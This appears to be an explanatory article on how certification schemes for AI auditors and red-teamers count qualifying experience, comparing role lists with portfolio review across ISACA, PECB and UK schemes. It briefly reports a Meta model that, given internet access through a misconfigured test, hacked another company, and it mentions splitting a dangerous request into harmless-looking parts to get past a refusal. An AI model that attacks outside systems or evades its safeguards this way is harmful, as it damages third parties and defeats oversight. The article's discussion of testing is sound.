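# How certification schemes for AI auditors and red-teamers define qualifying experience: listed roles or review of individual records

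## Certifying the people who test AI systems

An AI auditor is a person or organisation that checks an AI system or its developer against stated criteria and reports a conclusion. A red-teamer probes a system as an adversary would, to find harmful or insecure behaviour. Certification is a body's formal statement that a person meets set criteria of competence. Certifiers often look at an applicant's past work as well as an exam result. The past work that a scheme accepts as grounds for certification is its qualifying experience. Deciding what should count is hard in such a new field.

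Governments have started to rely on people who test AI systems. Nearly 30 countries support a joint statement calling for independent evaluations of AI, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, and California passed laws on AI evaluators in 2026.

Mistakes in testing AI systems can harm other companies. In *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, Gold (2026) reported for CNN that Meta said Irregular, an independent testing company it uses, had misconfigured an evaluation. This gave a Meta model internet access, which it used to hack another company, according to Meta's statement. Meta called the error inadvertent, and experienced people also make inadvertent errors, so the case does not show that certification would have prevented it.

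### How the two jobs differ

An auditor works from criteria set by a law, a technical standard or the developer's own safety policy. The auditor gathers evidence (documents, test results, interviews with staff), weighs it, and reaches a conclusion that other people will rely on. Suppose the criterion is that a hiring tool's scores for men and women must not differ by more than a certain margin. The auditor has to work out whether the test data resemble actual applicants, whether the sample is large enough, and whether the developer chose a measure that makes the tool look good. Much of the skill is knowing when the evidence is too weak to support any conclusion.

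A red-teamer has no checklist to work from, because the job is to find failures nobody has listed. For example, a chatbot that refuses a dangerous request might answer it when someone splits the question into six harmless-looking parts, but a checklist can't include that trick until somebody has thought of it. The work takes technical skill and some deviousness. A red-teamer who finds nothing has shown only that one person failed to break the system in the time available, so the system may still be unsafe.

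In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) distinguish risk exploration, which identifies ways a system might fail, from risk determination, which establishes whether a suspected risk is real, how common it is and how severe. They say many kinds of people can contribute to exploration, while determination usually falls to developers or domain experts who know enough to set a sensible threshold. They drew this distinction for audits, but it also helps in comparing auditing with red-teaming. Red-teaming is closer to exploration, and an auditor's conclusion is mostly determination. Some audits begin with a broad search for risks, and red-teamers who find a fault normally try to reproduce it and assess its severity, but despite this overlap, skill at one job is weak evidence of skill at the other.

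AI auditing and red-teaming both draw on several fields. In their guidelines, Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, and his colleagues call for experts in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety, Jefferson Public Radio reports. They also say audits should examine the incentives inside AI companies. Hardly anyone knows all of that, so a certificate needs to state its scope, meaning the jobs or functions its holder can perform competently.

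### Certification, accreditation, registration and licensing

Certification is formal recognition of a person's competence. ISACA, a professional association for information-systems auditors, certifies people through its Advanced in AI Audit credential. Accreditation is one level higher and recognises that an organisation is competent to certify, audit or test. In the United States, ANAB accredits organisations that certify people (ANAB, 2026).

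Registration means being entered on an official list, which may not require any test of competence. A new California law creates a registry of AI evaluators.

Singapore requires a licence for penetration testing, an older practice related to AI red-teaming in which a client pays someone to try to break into its computer systems. Freelancers need one just as companies do, according to the Cybersecurity Services Regulation Office's *Penetration Testing Service Licence*. The scheme began in April 2022, with fees of $500 for individuals and $1,000 for businesses, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CSA Kicks Off Licensing Framework for Cybersecurity Service Providers* (2022). The agency's *Closing Note to the Consultation on the Licensing Framework* (2026) announced changes that include mandatory certification requirements and five-year licences. A government can therefore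 make certification a condition of a licence, and a certifier's view of whose experience counts then affects who may lawfully work.

"Accreditation" may mean something different to readers who come from labour economics. A research report for the UK government's 2018–2019 labour market enforcement strategy uses the word for a voluntary scheme covering the workers in an occupation, which is closer to what standards bodies call certification.

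### What goes into a personal certificate

A personal certificate usually requires an exam, a period of relevant experience, adherence to a code of ethics and periodic renewal. ISO/IEC 17024 is the general standard for bodies that certify people in any occupation, and accreditation bodies assess certifiers against it. ISO published the third edition in March 2026 to replace the 2012 edition (ISO, 2026). IAS, one of the accreditation bodies, has accepted new applications only under the new edition since 1 September, and accreditation under the old edition loses its international recognition after 27 March 2029 (IAS, 2026). A new scheme for AI auditors therefore has to follow the 2026 edition to be accredited by IAS.

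The ISO standard defines competence as the "ability to apply knowledge and skills to achieve intended results", and qualification as demonstrated education, training or work experience. Experience is therefore evidence about competence, but someone can have a lot of experience and still not be very competent.

ISO also distinguishes an applicant, who has submitted an application, from a candidate, who has met the application requirements. Those requirements can include prerequisites, and experience is often one that must be met before the exam. However, the draft of the new edition (ISO, 2025) lets a scheme accept prerequisites at any time before the final decision, so a newcomer could take the exam first and gain the experience afterwards.

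That draft sets out the certifier's duties in detail. George Anastasopoulos, who works for an accreditation body, compared the final draft with the 2012 edition and found the core concepts of the clause on certification schemes unchanged (*The New ISO/IEC 17024 and the Future of Competence Certification of Persons*, 2026). The published clause therefore probably differs little from the draft.

The exam must measure competence, by written, oral, practical or other means. In a practical exam, the candidate does a sample of the work under set conditions. The certifier must have evidence that results are comparable from one exam to the next. Whoever decides on certification must not have examined or trained the candidate.

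Experience is optional. ISO lists prerequisites among the contents of a scheme with the words "if applicable", which means that a certifier could leave them out and rely on an exam. One that does set them takes on several duties:

- It has to base them on a job or practice analysis, a study of the tasks in the job and the competence that each task needs.
- It has to publish them, and to ask applicants for material that objectively shows they comply.
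- It may not restrict access through undue financial or other conditions, such as membership of an association.
- Where it takes another body's work into account, it needs records showing that the results are equivalent to what its own scheme requires.

These duties allow certifiers to use either a published list or individual review. A certifier that uses a list has to trace every entry to the competence it represents, and one that reviews records has to show that its assessments are fair, valid and reliable.

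The draft makes a code of conduct optional as well. A code would be useful for AI auditors because developers often pay the people who evaluate them. Jefferson Public Radio reports that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California State Assembly member, has heard evaluators admit that they have to be careful if they want a company to let them back in.

At renewal, the certifier must confirm that the holder is still competent, and the holder's own declaration isn't enough. ISO wants the interval between renewals to reflect, among other things, the maturity of the field and continuing changes in technology. Both are reasons for short intervals for people who test AI.

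### One applicant, two rules

A role list is a published list of jobs, credentials or counted hours that qualify anyone who has them. In a portfolio review, assessors judge an applicant on evidence of their own work.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. An independent researcher has spent three years testing AI systems but has never worked for a testing company or held a job with "auditor" in the title. She has published four reports, one of which showed that a customer-service model would reveal other customers' addresses. The developer fixed the fault after reading that report.

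Suppose a scheme requires two years as an AI auditor, an IT auditor or a security tester, with a letter from an employer as proof. A clerk can check an application against these requirements in five minutes. An applicant who doesn't meet them fails without anyone considering the quality of the reports she has written.

Under portfolio review, assessors would read a candidate's reports, check the methods, perhaps ask the developer to confirm what happened, and then question her about her choices. She may pass, or she may fail if a co-author turns out to have done the difficult parts. If the assessors decide that her reports show she is good at finding faults but has little practice at weighing evidence against criteria, they may certify her as a red-teamer but not as an auditor.

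A scheme can also keep its list and add an equivalence route, which offers individual review to applicants who don't match the list. The researcher would then have her record reviewed, while most applicants would still go through the quick check.

If a certification scheme counts only listed roles as qualifying experience, it can accept someone who held the title of AI auditor for two years but only filled in templates, and reject a researcher whose job title is not on the list.

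### How to judge a rule

A rule is feasible if the certifier can find enough capable assessors, pay for their hours and answer applicants within a reasonable time. A list of qualifying roles is very easy to apply because a clerk can check an application against it in five minutes. Portfolio review is harder because it needs assessors who understand the work, and in a young field those people are scarce and have other offers.

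A scheme can be inaccurate in two ways. It can certify someone who is not competent (false acceptance), as may have happened with the template-filler, or refuse someone who is competent (false rejection), such as the researcher if she is as good as her reports suggest.

Suppose 100 people apply, 60 of them competent and 40 not, and the rule rejects 15 of the competent applicants and accepts 10 of the others. The rule is wrong about a quarter of each group, and 10 of the 55 certificates issued, about 18%, go to incompetent applicants. That percentage depends on who applies as well as on the rule. If 90 of the 100 applicants had been competent, the same error rates would have put it below 4%. A scheme that attracts mostly strong applicants can therefore look accurate even if its rule does little to separate competent applicants from incompetent ones.

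A certifier is more likely to learn that it accepted an unqualified applicant than that it rejected a qualified one. An unqualified auditor may miss something obvious after being certified, but the certifier will seldom hear about a qualified person it turned away, since that person may do something else instead.

When a rule depends on judgement, its accuracy depends partly on inter-rater reliability, which is how far two assessors agree when they judge the same evidence. If one would pass the researcher and the other would fail her, her result depends on who assesses her. But two assessors can agree and both be wrong, for example if both are too impressed by famous employers. ISO's draft distinguishes reliability, the consistency of exam scores across times, places, versions and examiners, from validity, the evidence that an assessment measures what it is supposed to measure.

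Resistance to gaming is how hard it is for applicants who lack the required competence to pass by misrepresenting their experience. An applicant might inflate a job title to match a list or put their name on a report someone else wrote. A rule can be accurate in its first year and much less accurate by its third, once applicants have learned how to game it.

### Why experience is hard to define here

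Older fields have clearer requirements for who qualifies as an auditor. Davis and colleagues note that in aerospace, third-party auditors under the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification regime must complete training in a specific quality-management standard. AI auditing has few comparable requirements, as their August 2026 scoping review helps show.

Davis and colleagues reviewed research on system integration audits, which examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with their surroundings or with other AI systems, rather than only the model. They started with 4,259 documents and kept 58, the earliest from 2019. At most two of the 58 (fewer than 5%) refer to an established standard or certification. The review counted more than 28 approaches to auditing, aimed at 33 qualities such as transparency, robustness and fairness. Nearly two-thirds of the documents (65.5%)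 propose or conceptualise a method instead of applying an existing one.

The documents are just as unclear about who does the auditing. Only 44.8% use the word "auditor", and most of those don't give the person's position, qualifications or skills. The reviewers found at least ten roles involved, including developers, domain experts and policymakers. The system's end-users take a leading part in 39.7% of the documents.

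The 5% figure describes what researchers had written about integration audits, only one branch of AI auditing, when the searches ended in November 2024. The searches ran mainly through academic databases, which the authors acknowledge may under-represent work in industry. Researchers proposing a new method also have less reason than working auditors to cite an old standard, so practising auditors may well follow standards more often. Even so, a certifier wouldn't find an agreed description of the job in these papers.

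Practices for running cyber evaluations were still changing in 2026. According to Gold, Irregular said after the Meta incident that it was developing a white paper on best practices for containment and for running these evaluations securely. An applicant with two years' experience of such evaluations would have done much of that work before the company had published its advice on doing it safely.

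Listed roles and reviews of individual records are both hard to use in AI testing. The author of a role list has to pick job titles in a field where titles are inconsistent and much of the work happens under other names. The author also has to decide whether 500 hours of testing a 2023 chatbot are evidence that someone can test an agent that operates a computer. Assessors who review individual records don't have to rely on titles, but they have no settled standard for judging the work, so two of them may disagree about a researcher's reports because they disagree about what a good audit is. The lack of a standard also makes the job analysis that ISO expects hard to carry out, because it is a study of what competent practitioners do, and someone first has to decide who those practitioners are.

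## Qualifying by listed roles, credentials and hours

The main kinds of entry in role lists are job titles, types of employer, earlier credentials, years in a field and logged hours of an activity. Each is a proxy for something about the applicant that the certifier can't observe directly.

### What each kind of entry stands for

The certifier treats a job title as evidence of the tasks that someone with that title normally does, and checks the title with a letter from the employer or a call to a referee. This works if the title means much the same thing everywhere, but works badly if employers give out impressive titles freely.

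A list can use the type of employer as a proxy for training and supervision. It might accept anyone who has spent two years at an accredited audit firm, on the assumption that such a firm trains its staff and reviews their reports. The certifier can quickly look up the firm and ask for proof of employment, but this shows very little about the individual, and freelancers can't qualify.

A certifier that accepts an earlier credential relies on another certifier's whole assessment. Checking the credential may take only a minute if the other certifier keeps a public directory. But any flaws in that assessment carry over, and the new certifier gets no evidence about subjects the assessment didn't cover.

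Certifiers use years in a field as a proxy for the variety of situations a person has dealt with. They check the dates on a CV against a manager's confirmation. But if a scheme counts only years, two years of daily auditing count the same as two years of auditing one day a month. Whether longer experience makes people better at the job is a separate question.

Logged hours are more specific because they are used as evidence of practice at a particular activity. The certifier checks a log and may contact people who saw the work. Some certifiers count finished jobs instead. BSI, the British standards body, asks applicants for its Lead Auditor Certified Professional status to give details of three full management-system audits from the past three years and, for the latest one, to submit a log with feedback from their line manager. Counting finished audits ensures that applicants have seen how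 an audit ends, which they could miss if they logged 300 hours only in the middle of other people's audits.

### ISACA: a list of earlier credentials

Eligibility for ISACA's Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) depends almost entirely on earlier credentials. Anyone with an active Certified Information Systems Auditor (CISA) credential, which ISACA also issues, is eligible. ISACA also accepts the Certified Internal Auditor designation and 14 accountancy designations, but only from holders with "an IT audit or IT advisory role focus". Its eligibility page doesn't define that focus or set a minimum time in such a role.

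An applicant goes through these steps:

1. She obtains an accepted credential, which she must hold before taking the exam.
2. She takes an exam of 90 multiple-choice questions in two and a half hours. ISACA's 2025 candidate guide gives 46% of the exam to AI operations, 33% to governance and risk, and 21% to auditing tools and techniques. She needs 450 on a scale from 200 to 800.
3. She applies within five years of passing, pays US$50 and agrees to a code of ethics. Her earlier credential must still be active.
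4. Once certified, she reports 10 hours of AI-related training a year, according to ISACA's *How to get AAIA certified*.

None of these steps requires more experience than the earlier credential did, as a certification chart from ISACA (2025) confirms. The experience that the list ensures therefore depends on what that credential required.

The CISA requires an exam and five years of professional work in information-systems auditing, control or security. According to ISACA's *How to get CISA certified*, applicants must have gained those years within the ten years before they apply, and a supervisor or manager must verify them. ISACA's *What to Do While You Wait for Your CISA* describes a waiver of one of the five years for people with general information-systems or general audit work.

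None of that work has to involve AI. Someone who spent five years checking who can log in to payroll systems could take the AAIA exam, but the independent researcher in the earlier example could not.

In an article introducing the AAIA, ISACA says it designed the certificate for professional auditors who already understand the auditing process and want to learn how AI is changing it. It therefore accepts the earlier credential as evidence of audit skill and uses the exam to test AI knowledge. This is sensible, since experienced auditors don't have to prove the same skill twice. But the article also cites research that people who audit AI systems need to know about the underlying models, data science, statistics and mathematics. Although the exam covers AI-specific threats and techniques for testing AI, its questions are multiple-choice, and someone can answer them without ever having tested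 a model.

The candidate guide also names the ISACA certifications accredited under ISO/IEC 17024. CISA is one of the four, but the AAIA isn't.

When ISACA launched the certificate, it accepted three credentials: CISA, Certified Internal Auditor and the US accountants' CPA. *Six additional global credentials now included among prerequisites* reports that ISACA added six more in July 2025, and its main eligibility page now lists 16. *How to get AAIA certified* still lists nine. A Hong Kong accountant who works in IT audit would find her designation on one official page but not the other, so even a simple list lets applicants predict whether they qualify only if the certifier keeps every copy up to date.

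### PECB: years and hours

PECB, a certification body based in Montreal, counts years and hours instead. Its Lead Auditor certificate is for people who audit against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies, responsibilities and processes an organisation uses to govern its AI. An auditor working to this standard might check that a company has a sound process for testing its chatbot, which is a different job from testing the chatbot itself.

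The current rules are in PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme*, last revised in July 2026. Applicants first take a three-hour exam with 80 multiple-choice questions and need 70% to pass. Sixty questions cover auditing and 20 cover AI management systems, including basic ideas such as machine learning. Applicants then need five years of professional experience, two of them in "Artificial Intelligence Management", and 300 hours of audit activities, which is less than eight weeks' work at 40 hours a week.

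To prove her experience, an applicant sends a CV and a form for each employer with the dates, the project, a description of the work, and a referee's name, job title and contact details. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor Candidate Handbook* (2024) requires two references from people who have worked with the applicant and can confirm her AI management experience. They can't be relatives or people she supervises. PECB's Certification Department then checks her audit log and may ask for more documents.

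The handbook also requires audit hours to come from a pre-audit (a trial run before the formal audit), an internal audit, a second-party audit (typically a customer auditing a supplier) or a third-party audit by an independent body. Another PECB document also accepts opinion audits and gap analyses, which compare what an organisation does with what a standard requires. Whether a consultant's gap analyses count therefore depends on which document applies.

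PECB lists nine activities that valid audit work should include, among them planning an audit, drafting reports, making site visits and leading a team. It's unclear whether an applicant needs all nine. If so, even a junior auditor must already have led a team and managed an audit programme, which PECB probably doesn't intend. If any one of the nine is enough, an hour of drafting working documents counts as much as an hour of deciding whether the evidence supports a finding.

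Applicants who fall short of the Lead Auditor requirements can get a lower grade. The 2024 handbook describes four grades, which all have the same exam. The last column shows the professional development that PECB requires for renewal under its current scheme.

| PECB grade | Total work experience | Of which in AI management | Audit activities | Development hours over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
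| Provisional Auditor | None | None | None | None |
| Auditor | 2 years | 1 year | 200 hours | 60 |
| Lead Auditor | 5 years | 2 years | 300 hours | 90 |
| Senior Lead Auditor | 10 years | 7 years | 1,000 hours | 180 |

A Provisional Auditor has therefore passed the same test as a Senior Lead Auditor, and the two differ in their records. PECB's *Certification Rules and Policies* doesn't require references at the provisional grade. If an applicant for a higher grade doesn't send missing documents by the deadline, the department decides based on what it already has and may award a lower grade.

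Provisional certification is a good way to limit the harm done by a rough list. A capable newcomer gets a certificate that shows she passed the exam, and she can pay $100 to upgrade once she has the required hours. But a client may see "ISO/IEC 42001" and "Auditor" on the certificate and miss the word "Provisional".

Renewal is less demanding than entry. Training, private study and conferences all count towards the 90 hours that a Lead Auditor needs over three years, so someone could apparently keep the certificate without doing another audit.

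### Two years' experience of a one-year-old standard

ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 on 18 December 2023, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). PECB issued the first version of its certification scheme less than a year later, on 17 December 2024, so no one could then have had two years' experience with the published standard.

The answer depends on the field the two years of experience must be in, which PECB describes in three ways. The handbook and the scheme use the term "AI management". The digital badge criteria in PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor* use "artificial intelligence management system". On a course page, PECB asks only for two years of work experience "in AI".

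The hours requirement is similarly unclear. The badge criteria require 300 hours of auditing AI management systems. The handbook's table of requirements lists the hours in a column headed "MS audit/assessment experience", where MS means management system, so audits of information security or quality management might also count. But the handbook's explanation of how PECB checks the hours is headed "AIMS audit experience", where AIMS means AI management system.

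Suppose someone applied on the day the scheme came out. She had worked for eight years, the last four running a bank's checks on its machine-learning models. She had logged 250 hours of information-security audits and 80 hours of internal audits against ISO/IEC 42001.

Her grade depends on which page the department follows. On the broadest reading, she has four years in AI and 330 hours of management-system audits, and qualifies as a Lead Auditor. On the narrowest reading, she has less than one year and 80 hours. That isn't enough even for the Auditor grade, so she becomes a Provisional Auditor, two grades lower.

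An organisation could have had policies and processes for governing AI well before December 2023, and her bank may have been one of them, but the narrowest reading assumes that an AI management system has to be built to the new standard. PECB would have to decide whether those earlier arrangements were close enough. Neither the handbook's certification rules nor the current scheme has a separate rule for experience gained before the standard existed. PECB says it evaluates each application and can ask for more documents, which leaves room for judgement, but an applicant can't tell from the published rules how PECB will use it.

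The problem has mostly gone away for Lead Auditors, since anyone who began working with the standard when it came out reached two years in December 2025. It remains for Senior Lead Auditors, the top grade, who need seven years. If only work under the standard counted, nobody could qualify until December 2030, so PECB must have credited earlier work for anyone it certifies at that grade before then.

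A certifier could fix this with a published transitional rule. For the first three years, for example, it could accept work in model validation, algorithmic impact assessment or AI risk management in place of work under the standard. Applicants would know whether their experience counted, and the certifier would have to explain why those kinds of work are similar enough. The same problem will arise with any rule that requires years of experience with a new kind of AI system.

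### Certificates that ask for less, or for something else

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, launched its AI Governance Professional certificate in 2024 without an experience requirement, which makes it closest to PECB's provisional grade. The certificate covers AI governance in general, so holders have shown knowledge of the field but not necessarily any skill at auditing.

Some certifiers base their certificates on their own training. BABL AI, an audit firm, runs courses that lead to an auditor certificate. ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI systems, trains and examines people on those criteria. A certifier that teaches its candidates knows what they have covered, but it has an interest in passing them. ISO/IEC 17024 keeps trainers out of the certification decision for this reason.

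EC-Council (2026), a cybersecurity training and certification company, accepts candidates for its Certified AI Governance Auditor certificate if they take the official training and have two years of relevant experience, hold an active recognised credential, or have equivalent experience in audit, governance, risk, compliance, privacy or information security. As at ISACA, someone can qualify on work that had nothing to do with AI. EC-Council adds a practical element in which candidates audit a fictional company one control at a time, which should partly make up for a lack of AI experience. However, the details come from the company's own press release, and the certificate is too new to have a track record.

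### Why a certifier might prefer a list

A list of requirements lets people plan how to qualify. A junior auditor who reads PECB's requirements knows that she needs another 120 hours and can look for internal audits to supply them. If the rule instead required "substantial relevant experience", she would have to guess whether she qualified, and might pay a $500 application fee before learning that she didn't. Employers can also work out which of their staff will qualify next year.

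Listed requirements are quick to check, which matters when experts are scarce. NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, from the US government's telecommunications and information agency, warns that the supply of capable evaluators lags behind the pace of AI innovation. Checking applicants against a list leaves those evaluators free to test AI. PECB says its application takes only a few minutes to complete. The department's checks take longer, but they don't require anyone to judge the quality of an old audit report.

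Lists also make appeals easier. An applicant has 30 days to complain about a PECB decision, PECB has 30 working days to reply in writing, and she can then appeal. If the dispute is about whether she has 290 hours or 310, adding up the log again will settle it. A dispute about whether her reports showed good judgement is much harder to settle, because the people hearing the appeal would have to read the reports and might disagree with the first reviewers. A clear list also makes favouritism harder to hide, since anyone can see if a rejected applicant met the same requirements as an accepted one.

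These advantages shrink when the listed entries are vague. The clerk has to judge whether an applicant's experience fits "AI management" or "IT advisory role focus", and the applicant may never learn how the clerk decided. The process is then as unpredictable as individual review, without the benefit of someone reading the applicant's work.

### The work that lists leave out

People who write eligibility lists tend to start from the professions they know. When ISACA added to its AAIA list, for example, it admitted accountants from more countries but nobody from machine learning, statistics or security testing.

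PECB's numbers may have a similar history. An unofficial copy of its requirements for environmental management systems auditors sets the same thresholds for the Auditor grade as the AI scheme does: two years of work, one of them in the specialism, and 200 audit hours. If the copy is accurate, PECB probably applies a standard formula across subjects. The thresholds could still suit AI auditing, because planning an audit and following up on faults may take about as long to learn in either field. PECB says it used a job analysis and survey results to define the competences for the AI certificate, but it would be surprising if a separate study of AI auditing had produced exactly the same thresholds.

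For Lead Auditors, PECB counts the nine general audit tasks described earlier. For Lead Implementers, who set up AI management systems, it counts project work from a separate list of 15 activities, such as developing machine-learning models, designing data pipelines and building sentiment-analysis tools. Neither list includes red-teaming, or testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour, so a person could do only that work for three years and have no hours that clearly count towards either certificate.

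Formal credentials are also only part of what makes someone suitable. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting the context of AI evaluations, recommends describing auditors' domain expertise, experience, technical familiarity, formal credentials, stakeholder perspectives and social position. It adds that red-teaming needs adversarial thinking and security expertise. A list can cover credentials and some kinds of experience, but it's hard to see what entry would show adversarial thinking other than the attacks a person has carried out, which someone would have to review.

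A certifier who counts hours of auditing can end up counting different kinds of work, because people use the word "audit" loosely. Davis and colleagues set three conditions for an audit: independent auditors, systematic adherence to a standard or certification, and evaluation of the whole system for system-level risks. They found that what researchers call audits of integrated AI systems look more like evaluations than formal audits, and that many rely on existing evaluation tools such as risk assessments. Two applicants might each claim 300 hours of AI auditing when one has checked systems against a standard and the other has run benchmarks.

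Certifiers can update their lists, as ISACA did when it went from three accepted credentials to nine within months. But they can add a role only after it has a name, and AI is reshaping roles in security and governance "faster than they can be defined", according to ITPro's *Inside ISACA's race to help its members stay current* (2026). The people left out in the meantime will often be those doing the newest work, which is a particular problem for a certificate meant to cover new risks.

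### Should the list include journalists and law firms?

In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and three co-authors argue that certification should be open to a much wider range of auditors, including public interest groups, law firms and journalists as well as conventional audit firms. They compare AI auditing with audit systems in areas such as finance, health and environmental regulation, and conclude that AI oversight needs effective participation by third parties.

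There is a good case for counting work by outsiders, who have found faults that companies had little reason to look for. In *Machine Bias* (2016), ProPublica journalists examined COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, using scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who didn't go on to reoffend, the software had rated Black defendants as high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants. This was some of the most influential work on a deployed algorithm, but it would be hard to fit into PECB's categories of valid audit experience, and a reporter could do it without any of the credentials on ISACA's list.

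Certification starts to matter to outsiders when something valuable depends on it. If a law gave certified auditors access to a company's models and data, a narrow list of qualifying roles would limit that access mainly to firms that hope to be hired again. The outsiders with the least to lose from a harsh report would have to rely on public information.

The best reply is that a certificate is about a person's competence, and working for a newspaper or a law firm is poor evidence of that. The argument over COMPAS shows why competence matters. The software's developer answered the accusation of racial bias by saying that a given score predicted reoffending about equally well for Black and white defendants. Researchers later showed that when two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score generally can't be equally predictive for both and also have equal error rates. An auditor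 has to understand this to know what a finding of bias means, and only some journalists and accountants do.

Certification might also hinder journalists. PECB's code of ethics, for example, requires certified people to keep information from employers and clients confidential. A reporter given access to a company's systems on similar terms might be unable to publish what she found.

The reply is convincing against adding types of employer to a list, but much weaker against adding types of work. A certifier could count a published investigation that tested an AI system and disclosed its methods, whoever paid for it, and then give the investigator the same exam as everyone else. A legislature could directly grant access or legal protection to outside researchers who don't want a certificate. That would address most of Raji and her co-authors' concerns without asking a certifier to treat press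 credentials as evidence of statistical skill.

### Proposals for safety auditors and red-teamers

Proposals to professionalise the field tend to discuss competencies more than jobs. NTIA's report quotes research that "strongly supports training, standardization, and accreditation for third-party AI auditors". A-LIGN's *The Seville Declaration on the Professionalisation of AI Auditing* commits its signatories to defining and sharing core competencies, methods and ethical principles for AI auditors, and to aligning their practice with standards that include ISO/IEC 42001. A certification scheme would still have to turn those competencies into job titles, credentials or hours before a clerk could check an application against them.

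OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network* (2023) listed criteria for outside experts who would test its models, although membership of the network wasn't a certification. The criteria included "demonstrated expertise or experience in a particular domain relevant to red teaming", no conflicts of interest, diverse backgrounds and fluency in more than one language. Checking languages took little judgement, but to assess expertise OpenAI needed someone who could review a chemist's or a lawyer's record and decide whether it would help to find faults in a model. OpenAI also chose members separately for each project, so acceptance into the network didn't mean that a person was suitable for testing every model.

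## Qualifying by review of an individual's record

The result of a portfolio review depends on how well the certifier has described competence and how well its assessors can recognise it in a file.

### The steps of a review

The independent researcher in the earlier example found that a customer-service model would reveal other customers' addresses. Suppose she applies to a scheme that certifies people who test AI systems.

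The scheme starts from four competence statements, which are short descriptions of what a certificate holder can do. The holder can find faults in an AI system, reproduce a fault and measure how often it occurs, weigh evidence against stated criteria, and explain findings to the people who have to act on them. The certifier also has to describe weak, adequate and strong evidence for each statement, or assessors will each apply their own standard.

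The researcher then submits her reports, along with a page for each statement explaining what the problem was, what she did and what happened. Because she chooses which reports to submit, the assessors see her best work. A certifier could correct for this by asking for a list of everything she tested in the past two years and picking one more report from it at random.

Next, the certifier checks that the work is hers. It can ask the developer whether it received the report and fixed the fault, call her referees, and ask any co-authors what she did. These checks also make it riskier to submit invented evidence, but they depend on busy people replying.

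Two assessors who have never worked with her read the file separately and mark each statement from 0 to 3. Both give her 3 for finding faults, 3 for reproducing them and 2 for explaining them. For weighing evidence, one gives her 0 because none of her reports uses an outside standard. The other gives her 2 because one report compares the model's behaviour with the company's own privacy policy. The scheme needs a rule for settling a gap like this, such as requiring a discussion or a third assessor.

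The result also depends on how the scheme combines the marks. If the assessors settle on 0, her average is 2. She passes if the scheme requires an average of 2, but fails if it requires at least 1 on every statement. A minimum on every statement makes more sense for auditors, because a client who relies on an auditor's conclusion gains little from the auditor's skill at breaking chatbots.

In an interview, the assessors can follow up on their doubts. They might ask why she ran 200 test conversations rather than 50, or what she would have concluded if the developer hadn't been able to reproduce the leak. Someone who did the work can usually answer, though a good tester may do badly because of nerves or having to speak a second language.

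Someone who neither examined nor trained the candidate should make the final decision, as in ISO's draft. A rejection letter should name the statement she failed and the missing evidence, so that she knows what to work on.

If an applicant appeals, the certifier can limit its review to procedure, such as whether an assessor competes with her for clients or overlooked a report. This is quick but does not correct a bad judgement. The certifier can instead give her file to two new assessors, which takes about as much work as the original review.

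### What auditors and red-teamers could file

| Evidence | Who would file it | What assessors can learn from it | What they can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed audit reports | Auditors | Whether the conclusion follows from the evidence in the report | Who did the testing, and what a manager rewrote |
| A method that other people reuse | Auditors | That other practitioners found it clear and useful | Whether its inventor can apply it to a difficult client |
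| Referees | Both | How the applicant works under pressure, and what she did herself | Whether the referee owes her a favour |
| Vulnerability reports that a developer has confirmed | Red-teamers | That the fault was real | How many attempts it took, and which real faults the developer wouldn't confirm |
| Published evaluations | Red-teamers, some auditors | The design, the sample and the statistics | Whether anyone independent checked the results |
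| Competition results | Red-teamers | How she compares with others on the same task | Whether she can plan a test, handle a live system safely or write a usable report |

Confirmed vulnerabilities are probably the best single piece of evidence in a red-teamer's record, because a company with an interest in denying the fault has admitted it. Counting them is misleading, though, because finding ten ways around a weak chatbot's safeguards may take less skill than finding one failure in a system that dozens of people had already attacked. Assessors therefore need to know what the target was and who had tested it before.

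The hardest reports to assess are those in which the auditor found nothing wrong. The work may be excellent, but the assessor has to decide from the report alone whether the auditor looked in the right places.

Some items in a record complement each other. A competition result can show that a red-teamer works well alone, and a client report can show that she can explain a fault to the person who has to fix it. But a certifier that required both would be using a list again, and would turn away good testers who had never entered a competition.

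### Professional titles in UK security testing

Cybersecurity offers a more mature model. The UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body, has four titles: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. The Council sets the standards and awards the titles, while licensed bodies assess and recommend applicants, according to CREST, which is one of those bodies and also examines security testers. The Council calls this professional registration, but it is also a form of certification because assessors judge applicants' competence before they join the register.

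The UK Cyber Security Council (2025) worked with four licensed bodies in the year to March 2025: CREST, The Cyber Scheme, CIISec and ISC2. It approved 386 people for the register that year, up from 231 the year before.

The Cyber Scheme's *Professional Title Application Form* (2026) contains 18 competence statements under five headings: knowledge and experience, communication, management and leadership, integrity, and personal commitment. Many statements require more for each higher title. For example, a Practitioner must understand how to manage resources, a Principal must be able to manage them, and a Chartered applicant must be able to manage them in complex or high-pressure settings.

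Applicants choose between two routes:

- On the interview route, they send written evidence, name at least one referee and discuss their work remotely with an assessor for about an hour.
- On the attestation route, they skip the interview but write a fuller application. Someone who knows their work, normally from each employer involved, takes legal responsibility for confirming it.

The Cyber Scheme asks these referees how they know the applicant, whether they know of the projects, and which title they think she merits. A referee who signs untrue statements can be struck off the register along with the applicant. How often The Cyber Scheme checks is less clear, because it says in one part of the form that it verifies referees at random and in another that it will contact them.

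According to The Cyber Scheme's *Application Guide*, assessors judge demonstrated competence, not "job titles, length of service or potential", but applicants must still describe ten years of work. The interviewer must hold a title at least as high as the one the applicant wants. Other assessors then review all the evidence together. CIISec (2024) used the same three stages of documentary review, interview and final assessment.

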